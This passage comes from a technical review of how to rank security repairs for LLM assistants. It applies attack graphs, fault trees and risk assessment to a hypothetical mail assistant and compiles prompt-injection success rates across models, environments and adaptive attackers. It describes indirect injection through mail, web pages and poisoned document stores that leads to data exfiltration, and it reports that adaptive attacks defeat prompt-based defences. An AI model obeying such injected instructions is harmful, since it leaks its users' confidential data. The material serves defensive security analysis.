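| Main preconditions only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Attack step only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Preconditions and attack step | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

The smallest set of defences on the prompt injection path ties each session to the clinician's own device. This makes a hijacked computer less useful to an attacker, who can still take over an account instead, so the score falls only to 6.5. Protecting every precondition also requires stronger logins, short-lived sessions, narrower permissions and stricter encryption. Defences on the attack step include rewriting input into a standard form and separating instructions from data.

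The last set adds human approval for high-impact actions, at the highest cost level, but the prompt injection score stays at 5.3 because of the hardest-step rule. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a useful warning not to pay twice for the same reduction. But if clinicians caught half of the remaining bad actions, approval would halve the probability of harm, and in a hospital that could easily justify the cost.

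The cost figures cannot be used to compare the sets of defences by reduction in exploitability per unit of cost, as the researchers intended. They give the lowest and highest level in each set, not a total. Protecting all the preconditions therefore appears to cost 2–3 and protecting one appears to cost 3, even though the larger set includes the same device check as the smaller one and five other defences. A hospital would have to estimate the working days for each set before it could choose between them.

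The improvements in the scores are also assumptions. Nagaraja and Bahsi decided which CVSS value each defence would change and recalculated the scores, but they did not attack an assistant to see whether the defences worked. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, so an input filter that stops a few injections could improve the score as much as one that stops nearly all.

One part of the calculation can lower a score when a team discovers more flaws. A majority vote among the preconditions determines the complexity of the attack step. Suppose a path has a single, easy way in and scores 7.5. If the team then finds two more ways in, both of high complexity, the majority becomes high complexity and the score falls to 5.9, although the attacker can still use the easy one. The researchers count ties as high complexity and call this conservative, but it also makes the system look safer.

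Another problem with the prompt injection tree is that it requires the attacker to gain a foothold in the user's channel even when the injected text is in a medical knowledge base or a translation. An outsider who can edit one of those sources does not need a clinician's account or computer. Stronger logins would leave that route open, so the score of 5.3 is probably too low for indirect injection.

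### Testing predictions against attacks

None of the three papers tests whether its ranking is right. Lv and colleagues came closest, but they tested every path AgentLens kept, so the order did not affect what they found.

Lv and colleagues' results could still show whether testing paths in priority order would have helped an auditor with less time. In Aider, AgentLens kept 19 paths and confirmed eight vulnerabilities. If each vulnerability belonged to a different path, an auditor who tested eight paths at random would find 3.4 vulnerabilities on average, and one with a perfect ranking would find all eight. Goose had 12 paths and 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, so under the same assumption every path would contain one and no ranking could beat a random order. Lv and colleagues could make this comparison for all five agents by publishing the priority and result for each path.

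At least one study of conventional networks has directly tested whether an attack graph predicts what attackers can do. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compares the predictions MulVAL made from vulnerability scanner data with the results of two days of real attacks. Attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had predicted they could not compromise.

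Sommestad and Sandström describe the accuracy as poor and attribute this mainly to scanner errors and the way MulVAL interpreted vulnerability information. Scanner errors are especially harmful to attack graphs because a path disappears if the scanner misses any of its steps. For example, a scanner that finds 80% of flaws finds all three flaws on a three-step path only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). A better scoring rule could not restore missing paths, since it can only rank those in the graph.

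The study tested one tool with one scanner's data, and today's tools may do better. It also tested predictions about machines rather than a ranking of repairs. But it shows that a team should not treat a machine as safe just because an attack graph has no path to it. At the time, Sommestad and Sandström knew of no earlier test under realistic conditions, although researchers had been proposing uses for attack graphs for more than a decade.

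### Claims of smaller backlogs

Practitioners sometimes offer their own results as evidence. In *From 8 000 “Criticals” to Fewer Than 200*, Nsiangani, Lemba and Ipoli report that five large European organisations switched from ranking findings by scanner severity to ranking them by attack path. Before the switch, each had thousands of findings that its scanner rated critical. Afterwards, each had between 40 and 200 in the top two of five priority levels. The top two levels are for repairs that block a valuable path or make it much harder to use.

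The reduction is weak evidence of safety, because the ranking is designed to put few findings in the top levels. At a car maker's finance subsidiary, the number of top-priority findings on remote-access paths fell to zero in six months, while the scanner still listed more than 6,000 critical findings. The team had repaired the flaws on the paths it was defending and given most of the others a lower priority. Whether this was wise depends on whether attackers could use the flaws it postponed.

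Nsiangani and colleagues report that the subsidiary suffered no successful attack through remote access in those six months, while other branches on the same infrastructure did. They concede that many factors affect such outcomes, but claim that the prioritisation method was the only systematic difference. The parent company and its subsidiary could easily have differed in other ways, such as how attractive they were to attackers or how quickly they noticed an intrusion.

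The evidence is also hard to check because the organisations are anonymous and the test plans and dashboards are not public. The published text still contains drafting notes, and Nsiangani belongs to a working group of the consortium that publishes the method as a standard. The self-reported figures show that a company can produce a much shorter list this way, which may well help an overworked team, but they do not establish that the shorter list is the right one.

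### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial would give different ranking methods the same system, the same findings and the same amount of repair work, then let attackers try to get in. Researchers could make many copies of an assistant and assign each copy at random to one of these groups:

- repairs in order of CVSS base score
- repairs in order of base score after removing unreachable flaws
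- repairs chosen from attack paths, with a separate group for each scoring rule
- repairs in random order

The second group matters because a team may get most of the benefit by ignoring flaws like L. If path scores do no better than a reachability check, they are not worth the extra work. The system should also have many flaws with published scores, because in the mail assistant, removing L would leave the second group with nothing to rank.

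The team that ranks the repairs should finish before the attacks begin and should not take part in them. The attackers should not know which method produced the copy they are attacking. Each group should spend the same number of working days on repairs, since fixing ten small flaws may take less work than redesigning one permission.

Researchers could use automated attackers to run enough trials, but the results would depend heavily on which ones they chose. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson tested four such programs for 1,700 hours on a practice network. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, Caldera 7% and Infection Monkey none. If a trial used only Infection Monkey, every ranking method might appear to work perfectly. Trials should therefore include several programs and some skilled people, who can change their approach when a repair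 blocks the obvious route.

The main result should be whether the attackers achieved the outcome the operator has to prevent, such as getting a confidential document out of the company. The time they took is also useful, because a repair that only delays an attack may give the operator a chance to notice it. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) measured this time in an international defence exercise and compared it with metrics that combine the CVSS scores of a whole system. Researchers should also check how well each repaired assistant still does its job, because otherwise a method that simply disconnects the assistant could score best.

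Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If attackers succeeded against 60% of the copies repaired by severity and 40% of those repaired by path, researchers would need almost 100 copies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to repeat the trial on different kinds of system, because a rule that suits an email assistant may not suit a coding agent.

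Finally, the attackers should record the route they took each time. If they succeed along a path that the team had ranked low, the scoring rule is at fault, but no scoring rule could have ranked a path that was missing from the graph.

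## Fault trees and failures without an attacker

An attack graph contains only routes an attacker could take. But a confidential document can also leave the company because the mail assistant sends it to the wrong person by mistake. Safety engineers analyse accidents like this with fault trees, which start from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and work backwards to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it.

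### Gates and minimal cut sets

Basic events are at the bottom of the tree, and the analyst does not break them down further. AND and OR gates connect them to the top event, using the same logic as the nodes of an attack tree.

Suppose a machine has two cooling pumps that share a power supply, and either pump can cool it alone. Cooling fails if the power fails or if both pumps break. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, here the loss of cooling. This tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the power failure and the other containing both pump failures. If each pump has a 1% chance of being broken at any moment, and they break independently, both are broken with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the power supply has a 0.1% chance of being down, it is ten times as likely to stop the cooling as the two pumps are, even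 though it is down only a tenth as often as either pump.

A minimal cut set corresponds to an attack path, because its events together cause the outcome. Despite its name, it does not correspond to an attack-graph cut, whose removal prevents the outcome.

The method owes much of its standing to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability from past cases, so the study's analysts broke them down into events they could observe, gave each a probability and combined these probabilities.

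An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. For the mail assistant, the initiating event might be the arrival of a hostile mail. The assistant ignores 95% of these mails. It obeys the other 5%, and the checking model stops nine in ten of the resulting actions, so 4.5% of hostile mails end in a blocked attempt and 0.5% in a leak. A fault tree for the leak would leave out the blocked attempts, but they give the operator a good chance to notice an attack in progress, since the operator should see nine of them for every leak.

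Fault trees differ from Schneier's attack trees in how the analyst calculates an OR gate. An attacker picks the cheapest branch, but accidents happen by chance, so the analyst combines the probabilities of all the branches. For the same reason, closing one branch does not make the others more likely.

### The mail assistant's fault tree

If the top event is a leak caused by a hostile mail or page, the mail assistant's fault tree has the same structure as its attack graph:

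Leak = (I1 or I2) and S and C and O

The minimal cut sets are {I1, S, C, O} and {I2, S, C, O}. Consider a task in which the assistant reads one hostile mail and one hostile page. S and O always hold, so their probability is 1. If the other events are independent:

P(I1 or I2) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069

P(leak) = 0.069 × 1 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.0069

The independence assumption is doubtful for C because the checking model is a copy of the model it checks, so the same text may mislead both.

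### Two ways to rank the events

Analysts use importance measures to rank basic events by their effect on the top event. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) compare two common measures in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. For independent events, Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain, minus the probability of the top event if the basic event is impossible. Risk reduction worth is the current probability of the top event divided by the probability of the top event if the basic event is impossible. The second measure is easier to read as the share of the risk that would disappear.

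If the assistant always obeyed hostile emails, the probability of a leak would be 0.10. If it never did, hostile pages would still cause a leak with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The Birnbaum importance of I1 is the difference, 0.098. Eliminating I1 would reduce the risk from 0.0069 to 0.002, or by 71%.

| Event | Current probability | Birnbaum importance | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
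| I1: obeys hostile mail | 0.05 | 0.098 | 71% |
| I2: obeys hostile page | 0.02 | 0.095 | 28% |
| C: checking model passes a bad action | 0.10 | 0.069 | 100% |
| S: search can read every file | 1 | 0.0069 | 100% |
| O: any outside address allowed | 1 | 0.0069 | 100% |

The two orders are almost opposite because Birnbaum importance ignores how likely an event is now. I1 scores highest because the assistant obeys few hostile mails today, and the risk would be much higher if it obeyed them all. S and O score lowest because they already hold all the time, so they cannot raise the risk further. Multiplying an event's Birnbaum importance by its current probability gives the risk that eliminating the event would remove. This is 0.098 × 0.05 = 0.0049 for I1 and 0.0069 × 1 = 0.0069 for S.

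A team should therefore use the share of risk removed to decide what to fix, and Birnbaum importance to decide what to watch. If an update from the model's supplier raises the chance that the assistant follows instructions in hostile mail from 5% to 10%, the risk rises by 0.0049, to 0.0118. S and O cannot change in this way.

Birnbaum importance also helps estimate the effect of repairs that only reduce an event's probability. Halving the checking model's error rate would remove 0.069 × 0.05 = 0.00345, or half the risk, which is a more realistic reduction for C than 100%.

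The 71% for I1 is probably also too high, because it depends on the attacker not adapting. An attacker who could no longer use mail might plant more web pages. Four hostile pages in one task would give a leak probability of (1 − 0.98⁴) × 0.10 = 0.0078, slightly more than the original risk. The figures for S and O do not have this weakness, because both are choke points.

### Leaks that nobody planned

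Now suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to a colleague called Anna, and the assistant picks a client with the same first name. We call this event W, for wrong recipient, and assume that it happens in one task in 1,000. W does not require S, because the employee already had permission to open the contract. The top event is now any leak of a confidential document, and the tree has another branch:

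Leak = [((I1 or I2) and S) or W] and C and O

The assistant can make this mistake in any task, including those without an attack. If 1,000 of 100,000 tasks include a hostile mail and a hostile page, attacks cause about 6.9 leaks. If the checking model misses mistakes at the same rate as hostile actions, mistakes cause another 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 10 leaks. Removing S would then prevent about 41% of the leaks, down from 100% when the tree included only attacks. Removing O would still prevent all of them.

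A partial repair can block most attacks but do little to prevent mistakes. If the operator allows requests only to the addresses of its clients and suppliers, most attackers can no longer get data out, but the assistant can still send one client's contract to another. The checking model may also be worse at catching this mistake than at catching an attack, since an ordinary email to a real client looks harmless. Showing the employee the full address before the assistant sends the email would probably help more.

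### Failures with no broken part

The basic events in a reactor's fault tree are typically failures such as a valve sticking or a pump not starting. W is different because nothing in the assistant has broken. The same model with the same settings may have sent a thousand documents correctly the day before.

Car makers have the same problem with software that recognises objects on the road. The ISO 26262 standard deals with parts that deviate from their specification, while ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards in a system that works as built but whose design or performance is inadequate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that under ISO 21448 a hazardous error occurs when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. For example, bad weather or an obstacle's unusual appearance may cause an object detector with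 an inadequate detection rate to miss something.

In a fault tree, the two causes become basic events under an AND gate. For W, the insufficiency is that the model guesses which person a first name refers to, and the triggering condition is that two contacts share a first name. The operator can prevent the failure by removing either cause. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes fault trees that go back further, from a driving hazard to a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of pedestrians. It also notes that the analyst has to name the hazard before starting.

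Whether a neural network's errors cause the whole car to fail can also depend on how long they last in total. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) already distinguished such errors from failures of the whole car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima work through the example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second. The car normally brakes gently, but it can brake up to eight times as hard to make up for lost time. They calculate that interruptions in braking cannot cause a crash if they add up to less than 1.97 seconds. If they add up to more than 3.57 seconds, the crash could fall into the most severe class of injury.

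The effect of an interruption also depends on its timing. In one of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples, two interruptions totalling four seconds lead to a collision at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same effect. They therefore adapt the fault tree so that its events are patterns of errors over time, and assume the worst case for each total duration.

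The probability of such a pattern depends strongly on whether the errors are independent. The 15-second approach contains 150 steps of a tenth of a second, and a crash requires braking to be missing in at least 19 of them. If braking is missing in 1% of steps on average and the errors are independent, the chance of a crash is less than one in a hundred trillion. But if the 1% arises because one obstacle in 100 looks so odd that the detector always misses it, the car hits that obstacle, and the chance of a crash is 1%.

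*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) uses a fault tree for a component that recognises unfamiliar input, and assumes that the component's results on different samples are independent. This simplifies the formulas but could make persistent errors look almost impossible.

### A fault tree for a car's sensors

Gansch and colleagues present a fault tree for a machine-learning perception system. The system has two sensors, each with its own recognition software, and a component that combines their results. The top event is that the combined system misses an object. The researchers invented the data, although they say it closely reflects a potential real application.

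Their published values fit a simple structure in which the first sensor can miss a small or largely hidden object, and the second can miss one that is far away in heavy traffic. The system misses the object only if both sensors do. The researchers then model the same system as a causal Bayesian network, whose links run from causes to effects. In this model, heavy traffic can hide objects, and each component can occasionally fail for no listed reason.

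| Condition | Probability | Birnbaum, fault tree (× 10⁻⁴) | Birnbaum, network (× 10⁻⁴) | Risk reduction worth, fault tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object far away | 0.3 | 3.92 | 3.52 | ∞ | 2.31 |
| Object small | 0.2 | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Object largely hidden | 0.1 | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.4 | 2.94 | 3.35 | ∞ | 3.59 |

In the fault tree, heavy traffic ranks last by Birnbaum importance because it is the most common of the four conditions. It ranks joint first by risk reduction worth, which is infinite because removing the condition removes all the risk. The mail assistant's S and O have the same combination of ranks for the same reasons.

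Both infinite values disappear in the network. Without heavy traffic, the risk falls by only 72%, because the second sensor still misses a few objects in light traffic. Similarly, the 100% figures for the mail assistant are correct only if the tree includes every way a document can leak.

Hidden objects also move from third place to first by Birnbaum importance in the network. An object is more likely to be hidden in heavy traffic, which also impairs the second sensor. Some of the harm associated with hidden objects is therefore caused by traffic. The correlation suggests that ensuring no object was ever hidden would remove 60% of the risk. When the researchers calculate the effect of that change but leave traffic unchanged, the reduction is 49%.

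They can also separate the routes by which one cause acts. About 82% of the effect of heavy traffic comes through the second sensor alone, and only 2% comes through hidden objects alone, so an engineer who wanted to make the system safer in traffic should start with the second sensor. The example shows that a fault tree can give a wrong estimate of how much a repair helps when two events it treats as independent share a cause. The exact percentages don't apply to real cars, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to test the approach on real data.

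### The objection from STPA

Some safety engineers object to fault trees more fundamentally. They argue that accidents in complex systems often arise from interactions between components that all work correctly, so a search for component failures will miss them. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this reason. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) describes her underlying accident model as designed for the complexity and interactions that software brings.

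An STPA analyst first draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst then considers four ways it could be dangerous:

- the controller does not give it when it should
- the controller gives it when it should not
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or continues too long

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a controller might do any of these, such as a false belief about the system's state.

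Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send a draft budget to everyone on a mail thread. An hour earlier, a colleague added an outside consultant to the thread. The assistant sends the right document to the right list, and the checking model approves because the action matches the request. The document has left the company, but the fault tree has no branch for this leak because the assistant neither obeyed a hostile mail nor misread a name. An STPA analyst might find the leak by asking when the command "send to everyone" would be unsafe.

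People who combine the two methods reply that they serve different purposes. According to Gansch and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends STPA, cause trees (an adaptation of fault trees) and statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. The German study *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to identify the triggering conditions. Analysts can then use a fault tree to organise them and estimate which matter most, which STPA does not do by itself.

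This reply answers much of the objection. Once somebody has thought of the consultant on the thread, the analyst can add "outsider on the thread" to the tree as a basic event, because a basic event does not have to be a broken part. Fault trees are worse at representing feedback, such as an employee who stops checking addresses because the assistant is usually right. Gansch and colleagues also criticize the combination, arguing that for systems using AI, these methods are either too abstract or depend on assumptions the systems cannot meet.

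### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Fault trees and event trees are tools of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer easily to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. The network's behaviour can also change with every new version, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers had not considered.

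The method mainly covers harm to society from general-purpose AI. It deliberately gives up depth to cover more kinds of risk, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at the highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible.

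Assessors also distinguish between incompetence-based and competence-based hazards. Incompetence-based hazards arise when a system fails at something people want, as when the mail assistant picks the wrong Anna. If the assistant instead obeys a hostile mail and searches the company's files expertly, the hazard is competence-based, because the system has succeeded at something people do not want. The distinction matters for ranking because a better model may make incompetence-based hazards rarer and competence-based hazards more damaging. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the greater harm, and note that standard tests of accuracy mostly measure incompetence.

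They trace how a hazard leads to harm by combining forward reasoning, with tools such as event trees, and backward reasoning, with tools such as fault trees. One of their examples shows why an analyst might need both. An attacker gets a document with hidden instructions into the collection that an assistant searches, and the assistant later retrieves it and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. If a supplier's files end up in the mail assistant's document search, an attacker has a third way to give the assistant hostile instructions. The six findings do not include this route, and the attacker would still need S, C and O.

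Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and have assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. This avoids false precision but can hide differences a team needs to see. A leak from a hostile mail has a probability of 0.005 and one from a hostile page 0.002. Both fall in the band from 0.001 to 0.01, which would not help the operator choose between I1 and I2. The operator could still see that S and O affect both routes.

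### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk. Several of the problems it lists for catastrophic risks also apply to the mail assistant.

The experts did not agree on which type of diagram suits which risk. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks rest on different assumptions, so two groups that model the same risk with different diagrams may struggle to compare results.

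Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Modelling the connections between inputs is laborious because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. The original mail assistant tree has five basic events, so its operator would have to consider ten possible connections. With ten events, there would be 45.

Most models are also static, while attackers and defenders respond to each other. Since a model can include only some of the ways things could go wrong, the workshop's participants thought many estimates were best read as lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound may be good enough for deciding which protections to add first, but is less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

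Validating a risk model may be the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the model is meant to estimate the risk before one happens. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model separately. For example, randomised trials can measure how much an AI system helps inexperienced hackers complete a task, and researchers can compare the results with the risk model's estimate for that step.

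An office assistant is easier to validate because its operator can record blocked attempts and misdirected emails. After a year, the operator could replace many invented figures with real ones.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing an uncertain input to see how much the result moves. W is a good input to test because its probability of one in 1,000 is a guess. Removing S would prevent about 87% of the leaks if the true figure were one in 10,000, but about 6% if it were one in 100. Removing O would prevent all of them in either case. The operator can therefore restrict outside addresses without knowing how often the assistant picks the wrong person, but it needs a better estimate before it spends much on S.

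The paper also proposes that modellers record their assumptions and revise their model when the evidence changes, for example when a much more capable AI model appears. For the mail assistant, replacing the underlying AI model would always be a reason to measure I1, I2, C and W again.

### Managing risk without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier doubt that risk analysis should start with probabilities. Conventional risk analysis lists every possible bad event, multiplies its yearly frequency by its consequences and adds up the results. They argue that this is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events, let alone estimate their frequencies when attackers adapt.

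They recommend choosing from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that engineers, doctors and others use when they cannot calculate the odds. Some are features of the design, such as a safety margin or several layers of defence. Others help people detect and contain trouble, search for hazards methodically, mislead an adversary, or keep options open. Without needing a value for I1, an operator could replace the mail assistant's single checking model with several different kinds of filter, and have the system stop and wait for a person whenever something looks unusual.

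The evidence for the catalogue is thin. Gutfraind and Bier cite an earlier study that applied it to a language model system that gave false answers. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies to be both highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. These figures suggest the catalogue is a useful source of ideas, but they do not measure whether the new strategies worked. The study also did not cover attacks.

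An operator with a long catalogue must also decide what to do first. Gutfraind and Bier narrow the list by asking how much damage a failure could do, what resources the project has and whether it faces adversaries. They say this can reduce the list to a few dozen strategies, which is still far more than most teams could adopt at once.

Fault trees can help here even without numbers, and Gutfraind and Bier include them among their qualitative methods. With W added, the mail assistant's minimal cut sets are {I1, S, C, O}, {I2, S, C, O} and {W, C, O}. O and C are in all three, and S is in two. An operator with no measurements could therefore apply the strategies to the outgoing requests and the check on them before the search permissions. Gutfraind and Bier expect teams to move towards probabilities as data accumulates, because frequencies may help them find cheaper ways to reduce the same risk.

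## Steps that depend on what the model does

A team that ranks repairs with attack graphs or fault trees relies on four assumptions:

- each step has a stable chance of success
- steps succeed or fail independently of one another
- the graph includes every path that matters
- a fix removes a step completely

The mail assistant's broad search permission (S) and unrestricted outside addresses (O) are settings. I1, I2 and C are model-dependent steps, meaning that their success depends on what a model outputs as well as on code or settings. The calculations for the mail assistant give these steps fixed probabilities and multiply them as if they were independent. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give good reason to doubt both assumptions. The completeness of the graph and the effect of a fix are separate problems, because they concern the diagram rather than the probabilities in it.

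### From one mail to a hundred

A single hostile mail leads to a leak with probability 0.005, as long as the assistant's obedience (I1) and the checking model's mistake (C) are independent. But an attacker can send more than one. If 100 mails succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 0.39

Suppose another path does not involve the model. The document search signs in to the company's files with a secret key, and an attacker who steals the key can download confidential documents directly. The operator puts the chance of this at 2% a month. The mail path's chance of success is 0.5% if the company receives one hostile mail a month, about 2% if it receives four, and 39% if it receives a hundred. The stolen-key path therefore ranks higher at one mail a month and lower at a hundred, but the security review never measured how many hostile mails the company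 receives.

The 39% also depends on what the 5% for I1 means. It could mean that every mail has a 5% chance of working each time somebody sends it, or that 5% of wordings always work and the rest never do. The table shows, for each case, the chance that the assistant obeys at least one of 100 mails.

| Meaning of the 5% | The same wording 100 times | 100 fresh wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Every mail has a 5% chance each time | 99.4% | 99.4% |
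| 5% of wordings always work, the rest never | 5% | 99.4% |

A tester who sends 100 different mails once each would expect five successes in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to send each mail several times and see whether the same ones keep working.

### What tests with repeated attempts found

Real models fall between these two cases. Developers publish system cards, which report pre-release tests, and some cards now give attack success rates by number of attempts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a benchmark of indirect injections written by participants in a red-teaming competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports how Claude Opus 4.6 did when operating a graphical interface.

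| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

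Repeated attempts help the attacker in every row, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. Opus 4.5 is the closest match to the mail assistant because its one-attempt rate is nearly the same as I1. Extrapolating that rate to 100 attempts as if they were independent would overstate the risk from a persistent attacker by more than half. Using the one-attempt rate unchanged would understate that risk 13-fold.

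Attempts aren't independent because some situations are much easier to attack than others. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a graphical interface, it gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. All of the successes, about 15, came in one scenario. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. The 0.54% average is therefore too low for an operator whose system resembles the weak scenario, where the rate is about 7.5%, and too high for one whose system resembles the others, where it is close to zero.

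The differences between models are larger still. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the first results of a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The 5% chance per attempt invented for the mail assistant would give a 54% chance of compromise after 15 independent attempts, which is well within that range.

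### The same model in different tests

Anthropic's card also shows how much one model's success rate varies with its environment. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models could reason at length before acting, and none had extra safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
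|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 7.03% (23 of 40) |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

Mythos 5's attack success rate is 66 times as high in a browser as in a coding environment. Part of the difference may come from the attackers, because professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks and an automated tool called Shade generated the coding ones. The models' ranking also changes with the environment. Sonnet 5 resists attacks best in code and in the browser but ranks third on the graphical interface, and on the competition benchmark attackers succeeded against it almost three times as often as against Opus 5 (5.9% versus 2.0% after 15 attempts).

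Results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also depend on the test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the model largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. A team checking whether a cheaper model would make I1 worse could get either answer, depending on which result it read.

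How often attacks succeed also depends on the application around the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one model in three simulated workplaces. Without a defence, 58% of attacks succeeded in a Slack chat environment, 19% in banking and none in an office workspace.

The failure rate also depends on how the attack arrives. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so an operator who used the direct-injection rate for I1 would underestimate it by a factor of almost 300. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

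An attack success rate therefore depends on the model, application, attacker, goal and number of attempts in the test. This is a problem for tools such as ATAG, since Gandhi and colleagues take its success rates from other researchers' papers. The tests in those papers may have used the right model version but a different application.

### Attackers who adapt

Many tests replay a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can revise an attack after each failure, which changes the results far more than repeating the same attack does.

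*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections on seven models that operate a web browser, with 1,024 tasks for each model. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker could revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

Adapting the attacks also reversed the order of two models. The original attacks had their lowest success rate against GPT-5.5, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. Adapted attacks succeeded on 65.23% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 30.66% with Sonnet 5. A team that chose between the two based on the original attacks would have picked the model against which adapted attacks succeeded more than twice as often.

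The results also depended on the attacker's goal. When the goal was a manipulated answer, Sonnet 5 gave one on 40.57% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 81.43%. When the goal was a manipulated action, meaning one that changed something in the application, the rates were 7.90% and 28.52%. The mail assistant's operator is worried about the assistant sending a document out, which is an action, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

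Published defences have the same weakness as published models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both reduced the success rate of a benchmark's fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. Human attackers also succeeded 265 times against the first defence and 178 times against the second.

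*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result after testing nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Three commercial models with default safety settings leaked every secret they held, two within ten rounds. Only a filter written in ordinary code worked, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

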